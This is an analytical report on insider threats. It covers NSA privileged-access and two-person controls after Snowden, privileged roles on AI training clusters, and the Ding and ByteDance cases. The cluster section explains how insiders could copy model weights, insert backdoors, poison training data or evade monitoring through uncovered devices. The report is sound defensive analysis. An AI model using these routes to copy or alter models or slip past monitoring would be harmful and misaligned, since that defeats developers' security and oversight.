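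In the summer of 2013, the NSA had just lost a vast number of files and couldn't say who else could take them, so it was sensible to remove access first and review it later. That urgency does not explain why the number of privileged accounts kept rising in 2014 and 2015 without anyone comparing it with what the agency needed.

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, also objected that the auditors seemed to assume an agency could remove the insider threat completely. "Eliminating all risk of insider threats is not feasible," he told them, according to *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (Savage, 2017). The auditors accepted this but pointed out that three of the seven initiatives had still not been effective. His objection didn't address that finding, because they were judging the NSA against its own list of promises.

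Smithberger's stronger argument was that the NSA's mission changed daily and that the agency bore most of the technical burden of a new computing environment shared by all the intelligence agencies. More systems may well need more administrators, so an increase is not necessarily careless. But the NSA had never worked out how many it needed. The auditors therefore recommended a consistent process for granting privileged access and regular checks of the numbers against what the mission required.

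### What later audits found

The same auditors returned the following year and wrote the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017). Redactions cover almost all of their findings, but much of the NSA's reply is readable. Admiral Michael Rogers, who had succeeded Alexander, accepted that the agency had suffered from "a lack of a prioritized comprehensive strategy" and from weak internal controls. He also agreed to the auditors' request that he check whether the initiatives the NSA had reported as complete had achieved their goals.

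The reply also helps explain why counting was so hard. Until August 2016 the chief information officer directly managed only the general office systems and the large mission systems. Other directorates ran their own networks and presumably appointed their own administrators. A reorganisation that month put all of the NSA's computing under one directorate, which then had to find every "enclave", the agency's term for a network separated from the rest. In November 2017 the NSA said it had a single authoritative list of enclaves but was still discovering new ones.

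The NSA expected to finish its security improvements between April and June 2018. Shortly before that, in a report covering October 2017 to March 2018, its inspector general found that the agency had "no authoritative system inventory", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. An agency without a full list of its systems can hardly be sure that it has a full list of the people who run them. HSToday reported that auditors had also told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had received the NSA's unsupported count in 2013, to improve its own management of privileged users.

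### Does automation remove privilege or move it?

Alexander's plan relied on automation, but a program that takes over an administrator's work needs the same rights the administrator had. Anyone who can change the program, or log in to the machine it runs on, can use those rights too.

Suppose 50 administrators each look after 20 servers and install updates by hand. Their agency then gives this work to a program that has access to all 1,000 servers and carries out the instructions in a central file. Forty-five people lose their privileged access. The other five maintain the program, and any of them could add a line to the file that copies the contents of every server. A betrayal is much less likely with a tenth as many people, but each of them can now reach fifty times as many servers. If damage is proportional to the number of servers, the expected loss is five times higher.

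The Swiss technician had this kind of access in 2012 because one piece of management software let him clone both the email server and the password server. That software presumably saved the service a lot of work.

Automation would have helped more against Snowden. If a program had moved the documents between servers, he would have had no excuse for copying so many, and doing so would have looked strange. A central file of instructions is also easier to check than commands typed by 50 people on different machines, because a colleague can read each change before it takes effect.

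But programs fail, as Snowden's patch did in 2012, and then somebody has to log in with full rights to repair the damage. So an agency that automates most of its administration will still keep some privileged accounts for emergencies.

Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013) reported that some experts doubted automation was the answer. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, shared that doubt in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), where he asked whether any administrator anywhere believed that 90 per cent of the job could be automated. He expected an agency with the NSA's computing power to need thousands of administrators, some of whom would turn out to be whistleblowers. Yet in *Protecting Against Leakers* he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, and said Alexander was doing this, though too late.

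The two views are compatible if the aim is sound and automation achieves only part of it. How much it achieves depends on who can still control the machines. A meaningful count of privileged accounts has to include the accounts that the programs use and those of everyone who can alter the programs. The public text of the two Pentagon audits doesn't show whether the NSA counted them.

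## Do two-person rules and monitoring restrain an administrator?

Two-person rules can restrain an administrator if they cover the actions a large theft requires, especially copying files to removable media. A rule that covers only the server room does little, because administrators do most of their work from a desk. Monitoring seldom stops a theft in progress, but it can expose one if somebody reads the logs and the administrator cannot alter them. The NSA announced a two-person rule in 2013. Five years later, its inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented the rule in its data centres.

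### Three kinds of two-person control

A server-room rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works in the room. It protects against someone pulling out a disk, plugging in a storage device or starting a server from different software. It does not affect an administrator who logs in from elsewhere.

An approval rule makes the system wait for a second person's approval before it carries out a command or opens a session. If the administrator at the imaginary agency wants to add an account to the list for ALDER, a colleague sees the command and the stated reason, then approves or refuses it. Approving every command gives tight control but interrupts the work constantly. Approving a session is quicker, because the colleague agrees once to let the administrator work on a particular server for an hour. But the colleague won't know what happens during that hour without watching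 the screen or reading the record afterwards.

Under a transfer rule, copying files to removable media takes two people. One lists the files and the reason for copying them, and the other checks the list against the files before they go onto the disc. An administrator under this rule can still read everything, but can't easily carry much of it away.

An agency can adopt any of these rules without the others. An administrator can still change permissions from a desk if the agency has only a server-room rule, and may be able to walk out with a backup tape if it has only an approval rule. Officials have used the phrase "two-person rule" for all three, so it is hard to tell what an agency's rule prevents without knowing which actions require a second person.

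### From cipher keys to system administrators

Pairing people in this way was well established for cryptographic keys. The American armed forces require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles Top Secret keys. They store the keys behind two combination locks, and no one person knows both combinations. A thief can copy a key without removing it from the safe, and the copy decrypts every message encrypted with that key. John Walker copied the Navy's keys while working alone, and the Navy tightened its rules after his arrest in 1985.

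Under the two-person rule, as defined in the American government's glossary of security terms, each person must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand. This is easy enough when the task is opening a safe, but on a server the only person able to recognise a suspicious command may be another administrator.

In June 2013 Keith Alexander told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for its administrators. The Secure the Net programme divided this work into initiatives, with one covering data centres and machine rooms and another introducing "two-stage" authentication for administrators. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the programme also included two-person control for transfers to removable media.

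In a classified annex to the report on the 2014 intelligence authorisation act, Congress then directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to all administrators in Tier 3, the highest tier, and to some in Tier 2. For the other agencies, it required only that the director of national intelligence report on what he was doing to lead them towards a similar rule "or similar safeguards". The act became law in July 2014. Less than two years later, Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's backups from a network where users shared administrator passwords.

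The committee's public summary does not specify which actions by these administrators needed a second person. In it, the committee complained that in July 2014 the NSA had not finished even "relatively simple initiatives", such as two-stage controls for administrators.

### The controls in the federal catalogue

American agencies choose their security controls largely from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Department of Defense Inspector General cited the April 2013 edition when auditing the NSA in 2017, and NIST published the fifth revision in 2020. The catalogue lists two-person control among several ways to limit administrators. NIST also recommends standard sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate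 or high impact.

| Control | What it requires | NIST baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Two authorised people approve chosen privileged commands or other actions | None |
| Separation of duties, AC-5 | The agency divides chosen duties among different people and sets their access to match | Moderate and high |
| Logs on a separate system, AU-9(2) | The system stores its logs on a physically different system or component | High |
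| Restricted log management, AU-9(4) | Only some of the privileged users can manage the logging | Moderate and high |
| Dual authorisation for logs, AU-9(5) | Two people approve moving or deleting chosen log records | None |

Separation of duties, which Gligor recommended in 1989, gives each person a separate job to do alone, whereas dual authorisation requires two people for the same action. Separation is less burdensome from day to day, but an administrator can still misuse whatever powers the job includes.

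NIST's baselines leave dual authorisation optional, even for systems where a breach would have a high impact. Intelligence networks follow separate baselines, which the Committee on National Security Systems draws from the same catalogue of controls. An agency that adopts dual authorisation still chooses which commands require it, so it could truthfully report having the control while leaving out the one command that opens other people's files.

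### Inside the server rooms

In 2016, auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General's office examined Secure the Net and checked the server-room rule at four sites. They read the sites' procedures, interviewed the managers, reviewed logs and tried to open the server racks. They reported that the sites followed consistent processes for deciding who could enter, but they found unlocked racks and other unsecured sensitive equipment at NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and the research laboratory in North Carolina. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys and was not overseeing people and equipment in the rooms closely enough.

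An unlocked rack weakens a two-person rule in a large data centre, where the second person may be fifty metres away behind other racks. Locking the racks lets the agency decide who in the room may touch which servers. The locks help only if somebody keeps track of the keys, so the missing guidance was as much of a problem as the open doors.

The NSA's inspector general found in its report for October 2017 to March 2018 that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access controls for data centres and equipment rooms, and that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. A server-room rule looks like the easiest of the three kinds of two-person control to enforce, since it needs little more than a door that opens only with two badges. The NSA's difficulty with it gives reason to doubt that an approval rule would work, because an approval rule has to cover every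 server and leave no way to run the command without approval.

### Proving who is at the keyboard

The 2016 auditors also found that the NSA had introduced its two-stage authentication for only some of the administrators who needed it. Officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they chose which second-tier administrators to include at first without a formal process or specific criteria. The auditors recommended extending the controls to all system and network administrators. The NSA agreed, but its plan left some of them out.

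The public text does not define "two-stage". The auditors tested whether the controls kept people out of systems, devices and networks they were not approved to use, which suggests that the controls limited what administrators could access as well as checking who they were. The term may therefore mean more than two-factor authentication, in which a user proves their identity with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a physical token. The House Intelligence Committee used a different term, multi-factor authentication, when it reported that the CIA had not yet introduced it for general or privileged users by August 2016.

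Stronger authentication would mainly have helped against the borrowed credentials. If an account requires a physical token, a colleague who has captured its password cannot log in with that alone. A token would not have hindered most of what Snowden did, because he was logged in as himself.

An approval rule works only if an administrator can't log in as a second administrator and approve his own requests. Agencies need to stop people from lending their login tokens, and preferably make the approver use a different computer from the requester.

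### Watching what administrators do

In its reply to the 2017 audit, the NSA set itself the demanding standard that no administrator should be able to act without being observed or to "cover his/her tracks". These are separate requirements, and recording every command meets neither if nobody reads the records and the administrator can delete them. The Swiss intelligence service logged its technician's copying, but nobody read the logs in time.

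In 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had not fully implemented technology to oversee privileged users' activity. The agency said it believed it had already satisfied one of the recommendations on controlling administrators. The auditors replied that the NSA still lacked technology-based monitoring of all privileged users. Redactions hide the details of the gap.

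The next audit, *The National Security Agency Enterprise*, appeared on 19 December 2017. It examined whether the agency had effective security controls and processes to protect its devices, systems, enclaves and networks from insiders and outsiders. The findings are almost entirely secret, but the recommendations that the Department of Defense Inspector General left readable point to some of the weaknesses. The Inspector General recommended that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network, work out how to monitor those without user activity monitoring, and test regularly that the monitoring tool was installed and reporting. Apparently some desktops still had no monitoring more than four years after Snowden left.

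The NSA agreed and said it had developed a way to identify which devices the monitoring covered. It said it tested this method in August 2017 and began using it regularly that September, with weekly notices about devices that did not comply. An administrator who knew as much about the NSA's logging as Snowden did could evade the monitoring by choosing a device it did not cover.

The auditors also wanted immediate action on one enclave whose name is secret. The NSA planned to remove unnecessary copies of data there and to separate physical access from administrative control, so that no one person could both log in to the server and reach its disks. The agency promised activity monitoring "where technically feasible", which implies that some of the equipment might not allow it.

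The NSA agreed with all ten recommendations, but the Department of Defense Inspector General classed two as resolved and eight as unresolved, and had closed none. The auditors class a recommendation as unresolved if managers reject it, or if managers agree but propose actions that do not address it. The NSA invited the auditors back to check its work once it had finished.

An agency that monitored every computer would still have to decide which alarms matter. Suppose it has 1,000 administrators who each work 200 days a year, and its software wrongly flags an honest administrator on 1 per cent of those days. That produces about 2,000 false alarms a year. If one administrator steals files every working day and the software detects it half the time, that adds 100 real alarms. About 95 per cent of the alarms are false, and investigators will have heard many innocent explanations. Snowden's colleague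 apparently heard a plausible one when he asked about the oversized network drive.

The agency can reduce false alarms by comparing the logs with the work that managers have assigned. A transfer of 50,000 files is suspicious only if nobody requested it. This requires managers to record what they ask administrators to do, which probably helps more than buying software.

### Searching people on the way out

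If monitoring inside the network fails, a guard at the exit may still find the disc or memory stick. In 2017 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the NSA was carrying out fewer random inspections at its entrances and exits than before it launched Secure the Enterprise, the successor to Secure the Net. The agency replied that the auditors had left out a second kind of exit inspection, which contractors performed without metal detectors, and that inspections had increased when both kinds were counted. The figures are secret, and an increase helps only if the additional inspections can find something as small as a memory stick. The NSA's director accepted that the agency had not established an adequate inspection regime.

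Two NSA insiders who had started taking material before 2013 went on doing so while the agency was carrying out its reforms. Nghia Pho, a developer in the agency's hacking unit, took classified files home from 2010 until March 2015. Harold Martin, a contractor, hoarded documents from several agencies for about two decades, until the FBI arrested him in August 2016. In 2017 the auditors recommended continuous inspections at the locations with the highest risk until the agency could pay for them everywhere.

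### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the rules have changed mainly on authentication, monitoring and temporary privileges. In January 2022 a presidential memorandum gave agencies 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication on national security systems. In July 2023, after Jack Teixeira's leak, the defence secretary ordered the creation of an office to oversee user activity monitoring across the department's networks.

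The Defense Department's zero-trust strategy of November 2022 is broader. A zero-trust system checks who is making each request, from what device and for what, even if the user is already on the internal network. The department wants its components, including the NSA, to reach a "target level" of zero trust by the end of September 2027. A July 2025 memorandum gave formal instructions for carrying out the strategy.

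The strategy aims to end permanent privileges for administrators. Each component has to set up a system for managing privileged accounts and move its administrators onto it. Administrators then request rights when a task requires them, receive only those rights and lose them afterwards. The Swiss technician had unrestricted control of his servers year-round. With temporary rights, he would have had to request access to the mail server on the day he cloned it.

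This differs from two-person control. In the strategy's more advanced stage, which components do not have to reach by 2027, software would automatically approve or refuse requests for privileges. Fatigue and friendship would not affect its decisions, but it could check only whether a request fits the rules, and a request from someone whose job was to move documents between servers would have fitted them well. The strategy does not cover how far the NSA has got on its own classified networks, and as of October 2026 the deadline is almost a year away.

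### Testing the controls against Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee judged that three fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced what Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected malicious use of tools such as Wget, physically disabled removable media for staff with no work reason to use it, and required two people to transfer data to such media. The table applies these and the other controls to each of his known steps. The assessments of the other controls are inferences from the published account.

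| What Snowden did | Most relevant control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded shared pages in bulk | Automatic detection of downloading tools (committee) | Exposes him, if it can tell theft from his normal work |
| Searched colleagues' network drives | Approval rule for opening other people's storage | Blocks him |
| Used a colleague's credentials | Physical token | Blocks later use of a captured password, but not a colleague who logs in for him |
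| Collected files on his own network drive | Alert about its size, and a check of the contents | Exposes him |
| Obtained a thin-on-thick workstation | Removable media disabled by default (committee) | Blocks copying, unless he has a work reason for an exception |
| Copied files to removable media | Transfer rule (committee) | Blocks him, or greatly reduces what he can take |
| Went back to his old desk after changing jobs | Removal of access on the day he left | Blocks him |
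| Carried the files out of the building | Random exit inspection | Probably misses him |

The table omits a server-room rule because none of Snowden's known steps required him to enter a server room. Such a rule would not have stopped him, though the NSA may have had good reasons to want one, since another thief might try to steal the disks.

An approval rule would have missed the largest part of Snowden's collection, because he downloaded shared pages with ordinary user access. Monitoring could look for the downloading tools instead, but it would have to distinguish what the committee calls "malicious use" from legitimate use. An alarm on every use of Wget would also have flagged Snowden's legitimate work.

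Disabling removable media would likewise have restricted ordinary analysts more than an administrator like Snowden. The transfer rule is the strongest of the three because it applies even to people with a good reason to copy files, but it works only if the workstation enforces it. Snowden was already breaking rules, so he could have ignored this one on any computer that had a working USB port and copied files without a second person's consent.

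These controls would also have reduced the number of documents taken more than the publicity. Suppose Snowden had smuggled in a camera and photographed a page every ten seconds. Photographing 1.5 million documents would have taken him more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, even if each had only one page. But he could have photographed 1,500 ten-page documents, more than news organisations had published or cited by August 2016, in about 42 hours. A determined leaker who knew what he wanted might therefore have caused much of the same public controversy without using a USB port. He could not have taken most of the military files, which the committee considered the greater danger.

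### Collusion

The most common objection to two-person control is that the two people may be working together. The invented figure used earlier was that one administrator in 2,000 turns against the agency in a given year. At that rate, a dishonest administrator who is assigned a partner at random has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting another dishonest one. In practice, though, partners are seldom random. Walker recruited a Navy friend, his brother and his son.

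To make collusion harder, NIST suggests rotating the people who approve requests. Choosing the approver from another team also helps. Recruiting an accomplice is dangerous, because the person may report the approach, as Adrian Lamo reported Manning when she confided in him. So a two-person rule can deter theft even though it can't prevent two people from conspiring.

### Approval without scrutiny

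Two-person rules probably fail more often through carelessness than through conspiracy. Someone who approves forty routine requests a day will soon stop reading them. A reviewer may be reluctant to question a friend, or may not understand the script he is approving. The record still shows two names, so the agency may feel safer than it is.

The usual remedies for careless approval are to apply the two-person rule only to unusual or dangerous actions, to require a reference to assigned work, and to submit an occasional false request to test whether the approver refuses it. Limiting the size of each request also helps. Suppose an approver properly examines only one request in twenty, but always spots a theft when he does. A thief who needs one approval for the whole collection succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If he has to divide it into 100 requests, and the approver's attention varies independently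 from one to the next, his chance of getting them all through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent. But dividing the collection doesn't help if the thief can send every request to an approver who never reads them, which is another reason to rotate approvers.

### Emergency access

If a server fails at night and the repair requires a second administrator, it may stay broken until morning. At an agency that supports military operations, the delay could lead to deaths. NIST warns organisations to consider this risk where safety requires an immediate response. Most organisations therefore keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal approval.

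A dishonest administrator can gain use of the emergency account by waiting for an emergency or creating one. Snowden's faulty patch cut several NSA sites off from the network, although nobody has suggested that he did it on purpose. The account should work only on the failed machines, expire within hours, and alert someone outside the administrator's team as soon as anyone uses it. The next day, a second person can review everything done with it. That review comes too late to prevent a theft, so the account should not be able to copy files to removable media, which is rarely necessary to repair a server.

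### Cost

If 1,000 administrators each need a second person for 10 per cent of their working time, the agency needs the time of 100 more people. If it hires nobody, its existing administrators have to spend a tenth of their time watching each other instead of doing their own work.

A two-person rule conflicts with the effort to reduce privileged accounts, because the second person has to understand the work and is often another administrator. Alexander announced both a two-person rule and a 90 per cent cut in administrators within a few months. An agency can ease the conflict by letting the second person watch the session but not type commands, which avoids adding a privileged account.

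It can also apply the rule more narrowly, as Congress did when it chose the highest tier and part of the next. If only 50 of the 1,000 administrators can reach everything, covering 10 per cent of their time takes five people instead of 100. Approving requests also takes less time than sitting beside someone. If a colleague spends five minutes reviewing each hour of work, the rule needs about eight people instead of the original 100, although the administrators also lose time waiting for approval.

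Two-person rules are harder to staff at small sites. Keeping one administrator on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends, holidays and sickness, so keeping two on duty takes about ten, even if the second rarely has anything to approve. A remote colleague can approve commands for several such sites, but cannot hold the second key to a server room. The Swiss intelligence service had only one database administrator, so it could not have introduced a two-person rule for his work without first hiring or training someone else who understood it.

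## Who holds comparable access on an AI training cluster?

The closest counterparts to an agency's administrators are the people who control a training cluster's servers, job scheduler, storage, accounts, and encryption keys. Any of them may be able to copy a whole AI model or alter it, and some may work for a cloud company rather than for the model's developer. Researchers with ordinary user access can often read the model too. In the best-documented theft from such a system, a Google engineer took files that his job entitled him to read.

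### How large is a model?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they are enough to run it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Its size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes. The checkpoints developers use to resume training are several times larger because they also record how the training program has been adjusting each weight, but a thief who only wants to run the model does not need to copy that record.

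Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. Compressing the weights to half a byte each, which usually reduces quality somewhat, would shrink the model to 500 gigabytes. The Swiss technician was accused of stealing about that much data in 2012, and he carried it home on external disks.

A model also differs from an agency's files in that a thief can't run half of its weights, but could still read half of the NSA's documents. Someone who copies all the weights gets the finished product of the whole training run.

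### From the processors' memory to storage

A large model is too big to train on one server, so the training program splits it among many. The program runs under a researcher's or team's account and can read and change every piece, because training consists of changing them.

A host administrator has unrestricted rights on the servers and can read the same memory, for example by attaching a debugger to the program. One server's memory holds only a fragment of the model, but host administrators normally manage thousands of servers with a single tool, so collecting the other fragments is not much harder.

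An administrator who controls the firmware (built-in low-level software) of a server's management chip can restart the machine from different software, as Ware's maintenance man could in 1970. A data-centre technician has physical access and can remove a disk or attach a device, but can get less from the memory because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

The job scheduler decides which program runs on which machines. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes Google's scheduler, the Cluster Management System, as the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres. On a typical cluster, a scheduler's administrator can start a job under a researcher's account, with that researcher's storage attached, without breaking into anything. The researcher then appears in the log to have started the job.

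Processors fail often on a large cluster, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint from which it can resume. Each checkpoint gathers the scattered pieces of the model into one set of files. The storage administrator may be able to read those files, or to copy them without opening them by taking a snapshot, which is an instant copy of a whole storage volume. The Swiss technician did something similar when he cloned the mail server. Encryption can prevent the storage administrator from reading the files, but it doesn't keep out whoever manages the keys.

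### Backup, evaluation and deployment

A developer keeps some checkpoints for months, often in another building with its own administrators. Suppose a program saves a checkpoint every two hours for 90 days, 1,080 in all, and the developer keeps one in fifty. The backup store then holds about 20 usable models. The early ones are weaker, but some thieves might prefer a checkpoint from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

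Researchers load checkpoints onto other machines to test them or train them further. More people can probably read the weights at this stage than at any other, and they don't need administrator rights. Manning was in much the same position on SIPRNet. If a company limits access to the training storage to ten people but lets 300 read the same checkpoint in an evaluation folder, 300 people can copy the model. A company can avoid some of this exposure by letting testers send questions to the model without giving them the files.

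When the model goes into use, the developer copies its weights to the servers that answer customers. OpenAI's 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that nobody can simply lock the weights away, because they have to be online for customers to use and on research systems for researchers to train. OpenAI counted those research systems, and the credentials that give access to them, among the possible targets for attackers.

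Deployment also brings in on-call engineers, who take turns repairing faults at any hour. They often hold broad rights on the servers because nobody can predict what will break. An engineer who logs in to a server that handles customer requests may find the whole model in its memory or on its disk, whereas each training server held only part of it.

The identity administrator, who decides which accounts exist and what each may do, matters at every stage. Even one who has never opened a checkpoint can add an account to the group that reads them. The key administrator has similar power over encrypted copies.

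### Which of these people work for another company?

Developers divide this work differently, so the table shows common arrangements, not those of any one company.

| Role | What the person could read or alter | Possible employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Disks and servers within reach, if encryption doesn't protect them | Developer, cloud company, owner of the building or repair contractor |
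| Cloud operator | The machines and storage underneath the developer's own systems | Cloud company |
| Firmware or host administrator | The memory of running servers and the programs on them | Developer or cloud company |
| Job-scheduler administrator | Whatever a job can reach | Usually the developer |
| Storage administrator | Checkpoints, training data and backups | Developer or cloud company |
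| Identity and key administrator | Almost anything, by granting rights or releasing keys | Usually the developer, with software that a cloud company may run |
| On-call engineer | Whatever the emergency rights cover | Developer or cloud company |
| Researcher | Checkpoints and code for their own projects, and sometimes for others | Developer |

OpenAI's 2024 cluster shows how the roles can be split between a cloud provider and an AI developer. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the company's research supercomputers at a high level. They ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Microsoft's Azure Entra ID checked who was logging in, and Kubernetes, an open-source program that assigns work to machines, gave each account rights according to its role. Microsoft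 therefore supplied both the machines and the login service, while OpenAI presumably decided which of its own staff got which rights.

OpenAI therefore relied on Microsoft's controls over Microsoft's staff, though this doesn't mean that a Microsoft technician could read OpenAI's models. The NSA was in a similar position with Dell, which employed Snowden, but he worked on the NSA's own network.

Google is in the opposite position, because it designs some of its own training chips and builds the software that manages them. The Department of Justice noted that Google also leases part of its supercomputing data centres to other companies, which train their own models there. Google's infrastructure engineers may therefore maintain machines on which a rival is training a model, and the rival has to trust that Google has denied those engineers access to the rival's files.

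OpenAI has since promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models. The promise is part of its security approach for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building data centres with foreign governments. If another company or a government helps to run the cluster, OpenAI can keep that promise only by watching people it does not employ. OpenAI's promise does not specify how many people it covers, the figure an outsider would most like to have.

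### Copying and tampering

A dishonest insider on a training cluster could copy material such as the weights, the training code or research secrets, or could tamper with the data, the code or the model. Protecting against one may do little to prevent the other. In the intelligence cases the main fear was copying, although Schulte also tampered with the CIA's logs and permissions to hide what he had done.

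The weights are large, so copying them leaves a trace if anyone is measuring the traffic. But a research secret can be short enough to write in a notebook or memorize. A paragraph explaining which method worked after a hundred failed experiments could save a competitor months. Ana Montes took secrets out of the DIA by memorizing them, and a researcher who changes jobs can hardly avoid taking some of what they know with them.

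People with several kinds of access could tamper with a model. Someone with write access to the training data can add examples that teach the model something false. Someone who can edit the training code can make the run fail or produce a worse model without an obvious fault. A storage administrator can replace a finished checkpoint with an altered one. The subtlest result would be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

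Someone with one of these rights can also use it to gain another. For example, an engineer may be allowed to edit the shared training code but not to read the weights. The training program can read them, so the engineer adds a line that makes it save a second copy somewhere the engineer can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to know who could change the access list as well as who was on it. On a training cluster, one also has to check who can change the programs.

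Tampering is easier to detect in a finished model than in one that is still training. The developer can calculate a fingerprint of a finished checkpoint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again later. During training the weights are supposed to change at every step, so there is no correct version to compare them with. Repeating the run would cost as much as the original, and small rounding differences can build up until the two runs produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, such as faulty chips and bad data, and a saboteur could blame the damage on these.

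### Linwei Ding: a Google engineer with permission to look

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software platform in its supercomputing data centres. He helped write the programs that let graphics processors, the chips most developers use for training, run efficiently. That made him an infrastructure engineer, someone who builds or runs a cluster, rather than a researcher who uses one.

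Google restricted the files in the case to employees whose duties concerned them, in effect a need-to-know rule. Ding was one of those employees. The Department of Justice wrote that his job authorised him to see confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported. Its description of how he took the files includes no use of administrator rights, so on the public evidence he used ordinary user access.

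He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like the original files.

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files and charged Ding over four sets of secrets, covering two generations of Google's own training chips, its graphics processors and the Cluster Management System. The February 2025 version counted more than 1,000 files and seven categories of secrets. All seven concern the hardware and the software that runs it, and none consists of model weights. Stolen weights would have let him run one model, but these files were about building the machines that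 train models. In November 2023 he sent a document about Google's platform to a chat group for Zhisuan, the startup he had founded in Shanghai, writing "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This understated the task, because replicating such a platform takes much more than documents.

Google missed its first chance to catch him in December 2023. On 2 December he uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google noticed. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Google suspended his access only on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Investigators then searched his network history and found a year of uploads that had begun 19 months earlier.

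They also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China. Whereas Snowden borrowed colleagues' credentials to see more, Ding lent out his badge to look as if he were at the office. This could have backfired, because Google had a system that alerted its security team when an employee's login and badge scan came from different locations.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He wrote that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer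 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explained that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Schulte's 40-year sentence was for a different theft under different laws, and partly for other crimes, but the gap suggests that a company can rely much less on the courts to deter its staff than an intelligence agency can.

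Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and on 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding, including Zhisuan and the startup programme that invested in it (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

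### The ByteDance intern who disrupted training

The best-known tampering case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In 2024 it dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that the amount was unusual for a lawsuit against an intern.

ByteDance told its staff in November 2024 that Tian had attacked his own team's training jobs that June and July by writing and altering code, which wasted computing resources. He was unhappy with how the team allocated those resources. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said he had disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but had not affected its official projects.

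Online rumours put the loss at more than ten million dollars, which ByteDance called exaggerated. The company had a reason to play down the disruption in public, but none to understate its losses in court, where it claimed 8 million yuan. At an assumed $2 an hour per training chip, that would buy 550,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for about 23 days. That is plausible for a research project and small for a company's main model.

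Tian denied it at first. *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cited ByteDance insiders who said he blamed another intern and complained to the police about the rumours. It also repeated an unconfirmed claim that he had planted code in a shared model, making its results rise and fall for reasons engineers could not trace.

IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* summarises a different account that he gave Bloomberg in October 2026. He said that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that this was wrong. A court had found him in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit his wages. By the time of the interview, investors had put nearly $30 million into his own AI startup, so he had a reason to make the episode sound minor.

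The difference between the two accounts matters for security. If someone shuts down a program, its owner notices within hours and can restart it, but if someone alters the code so that the model learns badly, the team may spend weeks looking for its own mistake. ByteDance's description fits either account, since code can also be written to shut down other people's jobs. The court awarded a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, but the reports don't explain how it reached that figure, so the award doesn't settle which account is right.

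They also leave open what rights his account had. Job schedulers normally let ordinary users stop only their own jobs, so stopping a colleague's job would point to privileged access. But teams often share machines, accounts or a folder of code, and anyone who can edit the folder can change what a colleague's job does. An intern could have done that with ordinary user access, so it would be a mistake to count this as an administrator's attack.

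Neither case is clear evidence of an administrator abusing a training cluster. Like Teixeira, Ding read what his account allowed, but Ding's job gave him a reason to read most of it. This lack of clear evidence doesn't show that the privileged roles are safe. Cluster administrators can hide their actions at least as well as agency administrators can, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer to deal with it quietly.

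### AI agents with accounts of their own

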